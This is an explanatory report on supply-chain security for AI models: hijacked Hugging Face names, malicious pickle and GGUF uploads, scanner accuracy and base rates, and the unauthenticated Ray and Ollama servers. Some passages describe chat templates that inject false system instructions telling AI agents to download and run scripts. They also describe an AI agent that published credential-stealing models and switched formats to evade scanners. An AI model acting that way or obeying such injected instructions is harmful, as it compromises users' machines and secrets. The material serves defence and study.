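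Suppose a company's program downloads "lab/model" each time it starts. The lab closes its account, and the program fails because the address no longer exists. A stranger then registers "lab", creates a repository called "model" and uploads a hostile file. The program starts working again, and its developers may assume the fault was temporary.

A transfer is harder to notice because the program is never interrupted. If another firm buys the lab and moves the model to "newlab/model", Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, even if the lab later deletes its old account. The redirect stops only when a stranger registers "lab" and creates a repository with the old name. From then on, the program receives the stranger's file.

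The developers could have protected the program by pinning, which means requesting one exact version. In the Transformers library, they would set `revision` to that version's identifier. Git, the hub's version-control software, computes the identifier from the files and their history, so different files have a different identifier.

| What happens to "lab/model" | Program that requests the latest version | Program pinned to an earlier, clean version |
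|---|---|---|
| The lab deletes its account | The download fails | The download fails |
| A stranger takes the name and uploads a hostile model | It receives the hostile model | The download fails, because the new repository lacks that version |
| The lab keeps its account, but a thief with its write token uploads a hostile version | It receives the hostile version | It still receives the clean version |

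If the stranger had kept a copy of the lab's old repository and uploaded its full history, the pinned program would work again, but with the lab's original files. Pinning therefore prevents the substitution, but the company needs its own copy of the model to keep using it after the original is deleted.

Pinning has other limits. It has to use the version's exact identifier, because a stranger can reuse a label such as "main" or "v1". Some models also fetch Python code from a second repository, which has to be pinned separately. A developer who pins a version that is already malicious will keep receiving it. A cryptographic signature could reveal that someone other than the lab had approved the new files, but only if the program checked it.

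Pinning gave users only partial protection in a case from November 2026. An account called Mir2k published two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file, which did nothing by itself. On 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), an update changed the chat template so that the model's replies included a command to unpack and run the program. Users who had pinned an earlier version did not receive the changed template, but they still had the malicious program on their disks.

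### Old names in other companies' catalogues

Saraf and Balassiano tested name reuse on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and Google's catalogue marked these models as verified. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that connected back to their computer. When they deployed the model, they gained control of the environment it ran in. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access to anything outside it.

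The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that referred to names a stranger could claim. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, offered affected models too. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its Vertex catalogue daily and blocking models whose authors had disappeared. This protects Vertex customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face.

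The problem was already known in 2024, when *Models Are Codes* cited a report by the company Legit Security on "AI Jacking" at Hugging Face. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the security company Sonatype, called it "repo-jacking by another name", referring to a known attack on software repositories. Some software registries put a harmless placeholder on a retired name so that nobody else can take it.

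In June 2026 Gu and colleagues reported that Hugging Face still allowed people to reuse deleted account names. They also found a related flaw in the web addresses of Spaces. Hugging Face replaces the slash in a Space's name with a hyphen, so "user/app-name" and "user-app/name" produce the same address. If the owner of one deletes it, a stranger can create the other and take over the address. Websites that had embedded the original application would then display the stranger's. The researchers found 152 websites with embedded Spaces, nine of them vulnerable to this attack, and consider that a minimum because such websites are hard to find.

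An attacker can also exploit a name before its rightful owner registers it. Hugging Face's temporary passes to private Spaces stayed valid for 24 hours, even if the account that requested them had been deleted. An attacker could register the name a company was likely to choose, obtain a pass for a Space and delete the account. If the company then created a Space with that name, the pass would open it.

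Company names are easy to guess, since 4,329 of the 8,462 organisations with Spaces used the same name as an organisation on GitHub. The names of Spaces are harder to guess, because only 515 of those organisations' 10,548 Spaces shared a name with one of their GitHub projects. The attacker would also have to repeat the procedure every day, so taking over an abandoned name is much easier.

### How far the safeguards reach

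PyTorch Hub loads its models' code from GitHub repositories, so GitHub's account rules also protect PyTorch Hub's publishers.

| Safeguard | Hugging Face | GitHub, for PyTorch Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Available by 2024 | Enforced in stages from March 2023 for people who contribute code |
| Narrow tokens | Default since May 2024 | Available since October 2022 |
| Secret scanning | On for all uploads since September 2024, but the owner has to act on the warning | Default for public repositories since early 2024, and blocks uploads with recognised secrets |
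| Verified organisations | Available by March 2023 | Available by 2023 |
| Blocking of old names | None as of June 2026 | Enforced for popular repositories since 2018 |

Hugging Face gives a verified badge to organisations that have shown they control a particular web domain. The badge helps users who look for it tell Alibaba's account from an impostor's. It does not show that anyone has inspected the organisation's models, and it does not stop an attacker from using a stolen write token.

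Version pinning was also available by March 2023, when *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* listed it among Hugging Face's protections, but each developer still has to choose to use it. Blocking the reuse of old names would protect everyone without any action on their part. Gu and colleagues recommend that hubs do this for the most important names, as GitHub does. GitHub's rule leaves little-used names open to reuse but covers those that would give an attacker the most victims.

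Some other hubs offer less protection. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no explicit security measures in the documentation for Kaggle's model collection, which relied on standard file formats and on running users' code in isolated notebooks.

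## From 2024: malicious uploads and the scanners meant to catch them

Login checks and verified badges make it harder to publish under someone else's name, but anyone can still upload a malicious file from their own account. Hubs rely largely on scanners to find such files. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, an open-source program that checks pickle files for dangerous functions.

Malicious uploads first drew wide attention in late February 2024, when the software company JFrog published *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog had built a scanner for models made with PyTorch and Keras, another popular library, and found about 100 on Hugging Face that did something malicious when loaded. That count excludes false positives, harmless files that a scanner flags by mistake, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users'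 machines* (2024). PyTorch models made up 95% of the total.

Few of these models seem to have been real attacks. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (technology24foryou, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had detected none of them, but that most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept. The best-known example, a model called goober2, tried to give a remote computer control of the machine that loaded it. But according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, goober2 and many of the other models apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them. The connection would still have worked the same way on a stranger's machine, whatever goober2's author intended.

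### How common malicious models are

*Models Are Codes*, also from 2024, covered far more of the hub. The researchers extracted suspicious code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, then traced what the code did with its data. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, report that the study found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 130 per million.

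Ali and Case found a higher rate with ModelShield, a scanner they built that runs each model and watches what it does. They scanned models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 390 per million. They found none among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models and finding 105 more.

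The rates are hard to compare because the two studies used different methods and defined "malicious" differently. Ali and Case describe only two models in each of their batches as real-world malware. As in 2024, tests and demonstrations probably far outnumbered attacks. The rate of serious attacks may therefore be closer to ten per million than to several hundred.

### Two models that passed the scanner

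In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged as unsafe. Both connected to a fixed internet address to give an attacker control of the user's machine. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* explains that PickleScan displayed an error while reading the files but did not report the dangerous functions in them.

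According to Candid.Technology, the private report went to Hugging Face on 20 January, and the company removed the models within 24 hours. PickleScan's handling of damaged files also improved. The case showed that a scanner may be unable to read a file, as well as passing or flagging it, and that a hub needs a rule for unreadable files. If the hub treats them as having passed, an attacker can benefit from confusing the scanner. If it blocks them all, it will also block harmless models in unusual formats.

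### How scanners work

Most scanners read a file without running it. For a pickle, they find the functions that the file would call during loading and compare their names with a list.

A scanner with a denylist flags only the functions its developers consider dangerous. Python and its add-on libraries contain a huge number of functions, many of which can be misused, so the list is never complete. A denylist also causes false positives when a function has both good and bad uses. For example, some YOLO models call `getattr`, a general-purpose function that fetches a named part of an object. ModelScan, an open-source scanner that uses a denylist, flags every file that calls it.

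A scanner with an allowlist flags anything its developers have not approved, so it is likely to catch an attacker's new trick but also to flag a researcher's new type of layer. PickleScan combines an allowlist with a denylist.

Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 706 harmless models from Hugging Face. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.2% of the files it could read, but could not read about 30% of the test files. Trail of Bits' Fickling, which uses an allowlist, wrongly flagged 99.6%. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177, or 25.1%.

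A scanner can also load the model in an isolated environment and watch what happens. This avoids judging functions by name, but loading a single model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start a program. Most come from PyTorch and other libraries, not from the model. Ali and Case cite an earlier tool, by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, that watched for suspicious requests without separating the model's requests from the libraries'. Of the models it flagged, 84% were harmless.

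ModelShield deals with this by tagging each request with the operation that caused it:

1. It identifies the file's format and prepares a suitable input, such as a random image for a model that classifies pictures.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process with limits on time and memory.
3. It records every request to the operating system and follows the tag into any other program the model starts.
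4. It compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of attack.

One pattern describes the theft of a private key. It matches only if the model opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as many bytes as it read. Opening the file is not enough, because ordinary libraries sometimes access sensitive files for harmless reasons.

This method misses attacks that do not happen during the test, such as code that runs only on a certain date, after a certain input, or with a package that the test machine lacks. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it also misses code that only works on Windows. It takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model, compared with 0.07 seconds for PickleScan. One copy can process about 4,856 models a day, so two could keep up with the roughly 6,600 repositories that users create on Hugging Face each day. One copy would need almost two years to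 work through the models already there.

Attackers can also build files to evade a particular scanner. Ali and Case found that no scanner limited to reading files caught all 29 published examples.

### What the tests found

Ali and Case compared seven tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
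|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other checks of the file | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Runs the file and compares it with normal models | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file and looks for attack patterns | 47 | 0 |

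PickleScan missed five files, some of which called functions not on its list. All 16 of its false positives and all of ModelScan's came from `getattr`. ModelAudit caught three more malicious files than PickleScan but flagged 75 more harmless ones, partly because it misclassified ordinary tables of weights as a known attack.

Two of the results reflect a mismatch between the tool and the test more than the quality of the method. Fickling could not open PyTorch's archive format, which most of the files used. The researchers had trained DynaHug's classifier on text-generation models, so it treated every other kind of model as abnormal.

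Many of the 37 files that ModelShield missed could not have hurt anyone. Sixteen only printed text on the screen, and four wrote a file with a name such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt" to an unimportant folder. One contained no malicious code at all. Four crashed or referred to files that did not exist. Another four were written for Windows, and five needed packages that were not installed. Once Ali and Case installed the packages, ModelShield caught those five.

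Of the 84 "malicious" files, 28 did nothing harmful when they ran. Whether a scanner should flag them depends on its purpose. A hub may want to know about any model that runs unexpected code, since the author could replace harmless code, such as a greeting, with harmful code. A company deciding whether to investigate a break-in cares more about what the file did.

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false positives without running the file. Their scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle machine without carrying out dangerous operations. It records each point where the file imports, calls or changes something sensitive, then uses the surrounding steps to infer what the file is meant to do. It should therefore allow a `getattr` call that rebuilds a layer but flag one that fetches a function for running system commands.

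DITTO's developers tested it on PickleBench, their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, or about seven. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false positives and has a maximum of 1, was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner. These results are strong, but a test on models collected by others would be better evidence.

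### Why most warnings are wrong

PickleScan flagged 95 of the 336 test files, and 79 of those, or 83%, were malicious. That percentage would probably be lower on a real hub, where only a tiny share of files are malicious, compared with a quarter in the test.

In the test, PickleScan caught 79 of 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a million files, 100 of them malicious (a little below the rate in *Models Are Codes*), it would catch about 94 of the malicious files and wrongly flag about 63,500 harmless ones.

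| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 63,500 | about 936,400 | 999,900 |

The chance that a flagged file is malicious is

malicious files flagged ÷ all files flagged = 94 ÷ (94 + 63,500) ≈ 0.0015

or roughly one in 680. The scanner is no worse than before. There are simply so many harmless files that a small error rate produces far more false positives than there are attacks to find. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

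If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flagged file, checking them all would take about 5,300 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The reviewer would find one malicious file every seven or eight working days, and could easily lose focus and approve a file because the last few hundred were fine.

Users face the same problem with less time and expertise. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for popular recent models. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who sees a caution on one file in three will probably learn to ignore it. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. One of them came from a publisher whose model had about 600,000 downloads a month, so the label had evidently not deterred many people.

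Catching the last six malicious files would hardly make PickleScan's flags more reliable, but reducing its false positives would. For half of its flags to be right, PickleScan could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 10,600, but in the test it flagged one in 16. At DITTO's rates, a scan of the same million files would catch all 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 7,000 others, so one flag in 71 would be right. That is almost ten times PickleScan's proportion, though most of the files a reviewer had to check would still be harmless.

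ModelShield produced no false positives on 252 harmless files, but that sample is too small to show that it solves the problem. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252, and it would produce about 10,000 false positives on a million harmless files.

### Why a test set may not resemble the hub

The calculation assumes that files on the hub resemble those in the test, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

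The number of false alarms depends heavily on the mix of harmless files. PickleScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of them in Ali and Case's comparison and 25.1% in Qin and colleagues' sample. At the higher rate, only about one flag in 2,700 would be correct. But a pickle scanner has nothing to flag in a safetensors file, so a million files of all formats would produce fewer flags than a million pickles.

The malicious files are even less representative. Researchers can only collect the ones that somebody has already found, often with the same scanners they are about to test. Scanner developers also update their lists after each published attack, so they may already have seen the test files. PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files in the test but only 23 (56%) of the 41 that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. ModelScan fell from 89% to 29%. ModelAudit did much better, catching 38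 of the 41. ModelShield's score on these files means little, because ModelShield found them.

Ali and Case made a fairer check by testing 10,000 models with all the scanners that only read files. They reviewed the 565 resulting flags by hand and found eight malicious models and 557 false positives. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. One flag in 71 was right, which is better than in the worked example, mainly because malicious models were more common in this sample. Nobody checked the files that no scanner had flagged, so the number of attacks that all the scanners missed is unknown.

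### Attacks in 2026

When Ali found the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, every scanner on Hugging Face had either returned "No issue" or not yet examined the file, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The file was 10.2 kB, far too small for a real model of that kind, which needs about 300 MB of weights. ModelShield checks for suspiciously small files before it runs anything.

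Later in the year, ModelShield found a fake version of MiniLM, a small language model, within an hour of its upload, but the fake already had 126 downloads. A malicious file can spread before even a fast scanner finishes checking it, unless the hub withholds new files until they are scanned.

In May, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it included a Python script that downloaded password-stealing software to Windows computers. The malicious part was an ordinary program that users had to start themselves, so a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, helped by download numbers that were probably inflated. The Hacker News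 lists six more repositories with a similar script. That month, The Next Web reported that Hugging Face was already working with JFrog and Wiz, another security company, to improve its scanning.

Two cases from November 2026 were even further beyond what pickle scanners can detect. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned the whole hub for hidden data and malicious chat templates in GGUF files, and found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

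Models from the account Mir2k made up 1,946 of these downloads. A Windows program hidden at the end of the model files could steal passwords saved in browsers, record what the user typed, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup reports that Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other companies to release. Mir2k could have filled them when users started searching for those names.

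The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and advertised them to people who work in security. Their chat template targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it did.

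Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm about any of these files. GGUF has no pickle instructions to inspect, and loading the file did nothing harmful, so a scanner that monitored the loading process would probably have detected nothing either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that Hugging Face's antivirus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and many language models are larger. Düzgün, who had previously seen both techniques only in laboratory studies, found the files by looking for the specific features of this attack and released the tool, gguf-radar. Pillar Security had demonstrated malicious chat templates in July 2025, 16 months before anyone reported them in a real attack on the hub.

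JFrog's case concerned the AI agent that published a fake Llama model on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's report, the agent was called ARTEX, and its model sent the passwords and keys it stole to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A company's network monitoring might not have noticed, because traffic to Hugging Face is normal on a machine that runs AI models.

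Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malicious code then published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. From these, JFrog learned that the agent was running on GPT-5.4 and was also operating a fake login server. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

The first model carried its malicious code in several places, including pickle files that PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked. The second, five hours later, had no weights and relied on `trust_remote_code` instead. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The agent had moved from a format that scanners inspect to one they mostly do not inspect. The places where it stored stolen data were otherwise empty, so JFrog knew of no real victims.

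### Removal and notification

Hugging Face usually acts quickly once someone reports a malicious model. It removed the two models of January 2025 within a day and the fake Qwen2 model within two days. It disabled the AI agent's repositories on the day they appeared. Outside researchers found the malicious files in all of these cases, so how long the files stayed online depended mostly on how soon a researcher looked.

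The five GGUF repositories had been online for two to five days when Düzgün's scan found them. They were still available when Düzgün published the results on 27 November, but Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. By then the download count had risen to 2,807, which was 379 more than Düzgün had counted.

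Removing a model from one hub also leaves copies elsewhere. On 29 November KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's online library, with 173 downloads. Its fingerprint matched that of the malicious file. Hubs could use such fingerprints to block known malicious files automatically, although an attacker can change the fingerprint by altering a single byte.

People who had already downloaded the models still had them. Faisal's account of the takedown does not mention Hugging Face notifying them. KIberblick advised readers to search their computers, servers and company model stores for the five names, and to compare fingerprints in case someone had renamed a file. This advice reaches people who follow security news, and they are probably not the ones who need it most.

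Notifying everyone would be difficult because people can download public models without an account, and a company's mirror may fetch a file once and pass it on to hundreds of employees. But Hugging Face could at least write to users who were logged in when they downloaded a malicious model. Without a message, they may never learn that the model was removed, because programs such as llama.cpp can keep loading a saved file without contacting the hub.

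## From 2024: tools shipped without a login, and how their flaws are fixed

Scanners inspect files that users download, so they don't protect a server that accepts commands over the network. Several programs for training and running models accepted such commands without checking who had sent them. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over servers running one of these programs, Ray. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes this as the first known campaign of break-ins through weaknesses in AI infrastructure.

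### Why the login was missing

Ray is an open-source framework that splits a Python program into tasks and runs them on a group of machines, called a cluster. Large models need this because they do not fit in one machine's memory. The company Anyscale maintains Ray, whose listed users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI.

Developers submit jobs to Ray through its dashboard, a control page backed by an interface that other programs can use. A job can be any code. Ray's *Security* page warns that Ray does not distinguish between running an experiment and installing malware, and that anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code on the cluster. It tells users to enforce security outside Ray, on a network they control.

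That assumption suited a laboratory, where a firewall kept strangers out and everyone inside was a colleague. A login would also have been inconvenient, because every machine in a cluster, and every computer sending it work, would have needed the same secret. Many inference servers started out in similar conditions, answering requests from the computer they ran on or from a few machines nearby.

Cloud computing undermined the assumption. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes ready-made deployment recipes on GitHub that made the dashboard listen on every network connection the machine had, sometimes including the internet. Even Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Industry experts the researchers consulted did not know it accepted jobs. Ray's developers therefore relied on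 users to restrict access to the dashboard, but many users did not know they needed to.

A single server is easier to protect than a cluster. TorchServe, an inference server for PyTorch models, creates a key file when it starts and turns on its token check by default, according to PyTorch.

### The report and Anyscale's reply

On 28 August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox (2023) told Anyscale about three flaws in Ray. The most serious was the missing login, listed as CVE-2023-48022 with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on every machine in the cluster and, in a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, try to obtain the cluster's cloud credentials. Ray's documentation described an optional check based on digital certificates, but the check could not restrict some users more than others, for example by letting them only view the dashboard.

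Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported the same problem twice in the same period through huntr, a bug bounty platform that specialises in AI software and pays people who find flaws. Neither report led to a fix, because Anyscale considered the behaviour intended. That November, Protect AI, the company behind huntr, published its own findings about Ray. Protect AI included a ready-made attack module that used the missing login, but did not list the missing login as a vulnerability.

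Anyscale responded publicly on 30 November. It had fixed four of the five reported flaws but declined to fix the fifth, a missing login, which it considered neither a vulnerability nor a bug. *Update on Ray CVEs* (Anyscale, 2023) explained that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. The company reasoned that anyone able to send the dashboard a request already had permission to run code, so the missing login gave them nothing extra.

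Anyscale also feared that users might trust a login too much and leave their clusters open to the internet behind a weak barrier. But the company acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised, without giving a date, to add a login in a future release as a second layer of protection behind the network.

### Attacks in 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported hundreds of Ray clusters with confirmed compromises and estimated that thousands of servers were compromised. Ray keeps a history of jobs, so the researchers could read the attackers' commands on the machines. Most of the clusters were already running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an intruder lasting remote control.

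On the machines, the researchers found passwords for production databases, private keys for other servers, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some Hugging Face tokens could be used to overwrite existing models, so a break-in at one company could have spread to everyone who downloaded its models. It is less clear how much the attackers took. The job history shows that they repeatedly read files of scrambled passwords. For most of the other secrets, there is evidence only that an intruder could have reached them.

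Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars, based partly on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. The victims' losses were probably much smaller. Oligo also said the attacks had gone on for at least seven months, but the earliest miner it found dated from 21 February 2024. Its evidence for a start in September 2023 was an internet address that had accepted connections on the relevant port since the 5th of that month, which doesn't show that anyone had broken in by then. MITRE also gives September 2023 as the start, but it cites Oligo for the date.

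The attacks continued after Oligo reported them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described new attackers who were exploiting the same missing login in November 2025 and might have been active since September 2024. They turned captured clusters into a network that searched for more victims, and rival groups shut down one another's miners to keep the machines for themselves. GitLab, a site for sharing program code, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. The attackers had moved to GitHub by the 10th, and when GitHub removed their project on the 17th, they opened another the same day.

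By then many more Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Oligo had seen a few thousand in early 2024, and Lumelsky and Elbaz give the new figure as more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another. The count came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It includes honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers, and the researchers had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Even with a generous allowance for decoys, many Ray servers were still exposed after two years of written warnings.

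### When the login arrived

Anyscale announced a login for Ray on 21 November 2025, three days after Lumelsky and Elbaz published their report. The login arrived in version 2.52.0 on 26 November, almost 27 months after Bishop Fox's first message. Each cluster has one token, which works as a shared password, and Ray rejects any request without it.

The announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), caused some confusion by saying that the login would at first be "opt-out", which normally means on unless the user turns it off. Users actually had to turn it on, and *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) still described it as opt-in the following August.

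The default changed on 2 October 2026 with version 2.59, but only for some users.

| Ray version | Token login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | None |
| 2.52, November 2025 | Available |
| 2.59, October 2026 | Default when a script starts a new cluster on its own machine. A cluster started from the command line uses the login only if a token already exists, and otherwise starts with a warning |
| 2.61, according to its documentation | Default for every cluster, including those that span several machines |

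The new default therefore reached developers working on one computer first. Large clusters of rented machines, which attackers value most, won't have the login on by default until 2.61, though their owners can turn it on sooner. This order makes sense for compatibility because a script on one machine can create a token and read it back without any work from the user. A company with a hundred machines has to copy the token to all of them before it upgrades, or its jobs will stop.

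Most users also run older versions for some time. Version 2.56.1 alone made up 14% of the latest quarter's downloads, according to *ray*, a download-tracking page on pepy.tech. That figure includes downloads by automated systems, which may fetch the same old version many times a day.

According to Ray's documentation, login tokens never expire, are stored unencrypted on disk, and cross the network in readable form unless the user adds encryption. Each token gives access to the whole cluster, so an intruder who steals one can do everything an intruder could do before Ray added the login. For this reason, Ray's developers still tell users to keep clusters on a private network.

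### A private machine that was not private

Another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, undermined the advice to rely on a private network. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops and had exposed nothing to the internet.

A browser on such a laptop can reach both outside websites and the local Ray dashboard. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking the label browsers use to identify themselves, but a web page could change that label in Firefox and Safari. Browsers also have a safeguard that stops one site from talking to another. An attacker could get around it by making the browser treat a malicious site and the local dashboard as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the laptop if its user visited a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement.

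Anyscale accepted this as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.52.0. A token would also have stopped the attack, as Saglam pointed out, because the malicious page could neither read nor guess it. Without a login, Ray depended on blocking each route from the browser separately, and the developers missed one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) records that versions up to 2.53.0 blocked browser requests to add or change things but not to delete them. A web page could therefore delete jobs or shut down a running service. Version 2.54.0 fixed this.

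### Is an insecure design a vulnerability?

CVE-2023-48022 describes behaviour that Ray's developers intended and documented, whereas most CVE entries describe behaviour that a program's developers did not intend.

Anyscale's argument is consistent. Any program that runs code for its users could be called vulnerable if strangers can use it, and a maintainer cannot fix a user's firewall. The company also fixed the flaws that counted as vulnerabilities under its own rules, including the browser attack, in which an outsider got past a boundary that the user had kept intact.

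The other side judges software by how people use it. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats an unsafe default as a flaw in itself and rates its severity at 9.3. On this view, developers who know that thousands of people leave the software open to outsiders share responsibility for shipping it without a login, regardless of the manual's instructions. Once Ray had a login, VulnCheck could also point to a specific fix, which was to turn the login on by default.

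NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, is still labelled "Disputed", which means that the CVE programme has not decided who is right. VulnCheck registered a separate entry for its complaint about the default on 26 November 2025, and the programme rejected that entry within a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives two reasons: the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the new entry conflicted with the old one. The first reason seems to apply to the old entry too, but the programme has not rejected that one.

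Many of the automated tools that companies use to check their software against lists of known flaws skip entries labelled disputed. In early 2024, Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database did not list the Ray flaw. Oligo Security called it a "shadow vulnerability" for this reason. The database had added the flaw by November 2025, but tools that found it still had no corrected version to recommend.

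Anyscale was probably right that Ray contained no coding error here. Its argument against requiring a login was weaker. It had feared that a login would make users feel safe enough to expose their clusters, but users exposed them in huge numbers without one. Its paid service already had such a login, as Saglam noted when announcing the open-source version. Users needed a prominent warning whether or not anyone called the problem a vulnerability. The catalogue handles this badly because it uses a single entry to record a fault, warn users and specify which version to install.

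### Ollama, and one weakness copied into many servers

Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, also has no login. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the packaged version for servers listened on every network connection. In 2024 researchers at the security company Wiz found a conventional coding error in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032. When Ollama fetched a model from a registry that an attacker controlled, it used a value from the model's description in a file name without checking it. This let the attacker write files outside the model folder and then run code.

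Ollama's developers released a fix, version 0.1.34, within days. It corrected the file handling but did not add a login, so an exposed server would still accept requests from anyone. Wiz found more than 1,000 exposed servers in 2024. In January 2026 the research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. They had collected addresses over almost ten months, so the number online at any one time was probably much lower, and a server on a home connection could be counted again whenever its address changed.

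Another weakness spread because developers copied code. An inference server often consists of several processes, perhaps on different machines, that exchange messages. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with its models, received these messages through a function in the ZeroMQ messaging library that loads whatever arrives as a pickle, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server. Meta switched to a plain data format in October 2024.

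In November 2025 Oligo reported the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. Some of the developers had taken the code from one another. A file in SGLang was labeled as an adaptation of vLLM's, and Modular had taken code from both.

Copying makes such a weakness hard to remove because someone has to find each copy, report it and wait for a separate fix. When servers share a faulty library, its maintainers can fix it once, and tools that check lists of installed packages can flag every server that needs the upgrade. Copied code isn't on those lists, and a CVE for one server does not alert the developers of another. When Oligo published its report, a year after Meta had dealt with the problem, Sarathi-Serve had no fix and SGLang's was incomplete.

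The risk depended on the network, as it had with Ray. These connections usually link machines within a private cluster, so many attackers would first have needed access to that cluster.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for controlling robots, had the same weakness (CVE-2026-25874). It can run a robot's model on a separate computer, and the two machines exchanged pickles over a connection with no login or encryption. Safetensors had replaced pickle in stored models but not in messages between programs. In 2011, a blogger had described a server with much the same flaw.

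### What kinds of flaw people find

Most flaws in AI software have little to do with AI. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) searched three public databases for flaws in the 230 open-source components for which huntr offers bounties. They found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then read the records to determine whether a language model was involved.

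In 2,772 cases, or 96%, the flaw had no connection with language models. Another 75 flaws were in software built around a model but could be exploited without using the model, such as one in a web interface that let users write files where they should not. An attacker needed the model in only 41 cases. The most common errors in the other cases were familiar from ordinary web software, including careless handling of file paths, pages that run a stranger's script, and requests that use up a server's resources.

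The list of components affects these percentages, because huntr includes general tools that many AI projects use. The researchers also left doubtful cases out of the group of 41. Still, the result suggests that ordinary secure programming would prevent most of the recorded flaws.

The researchers rated 51.2% of the 41 exceptions critical. In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or expressions that the model had written. In an early example from 2023, a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, answered arithmetic questions by running code the model wrote. Anyone who could ask a question could try to make the model write harmful code.

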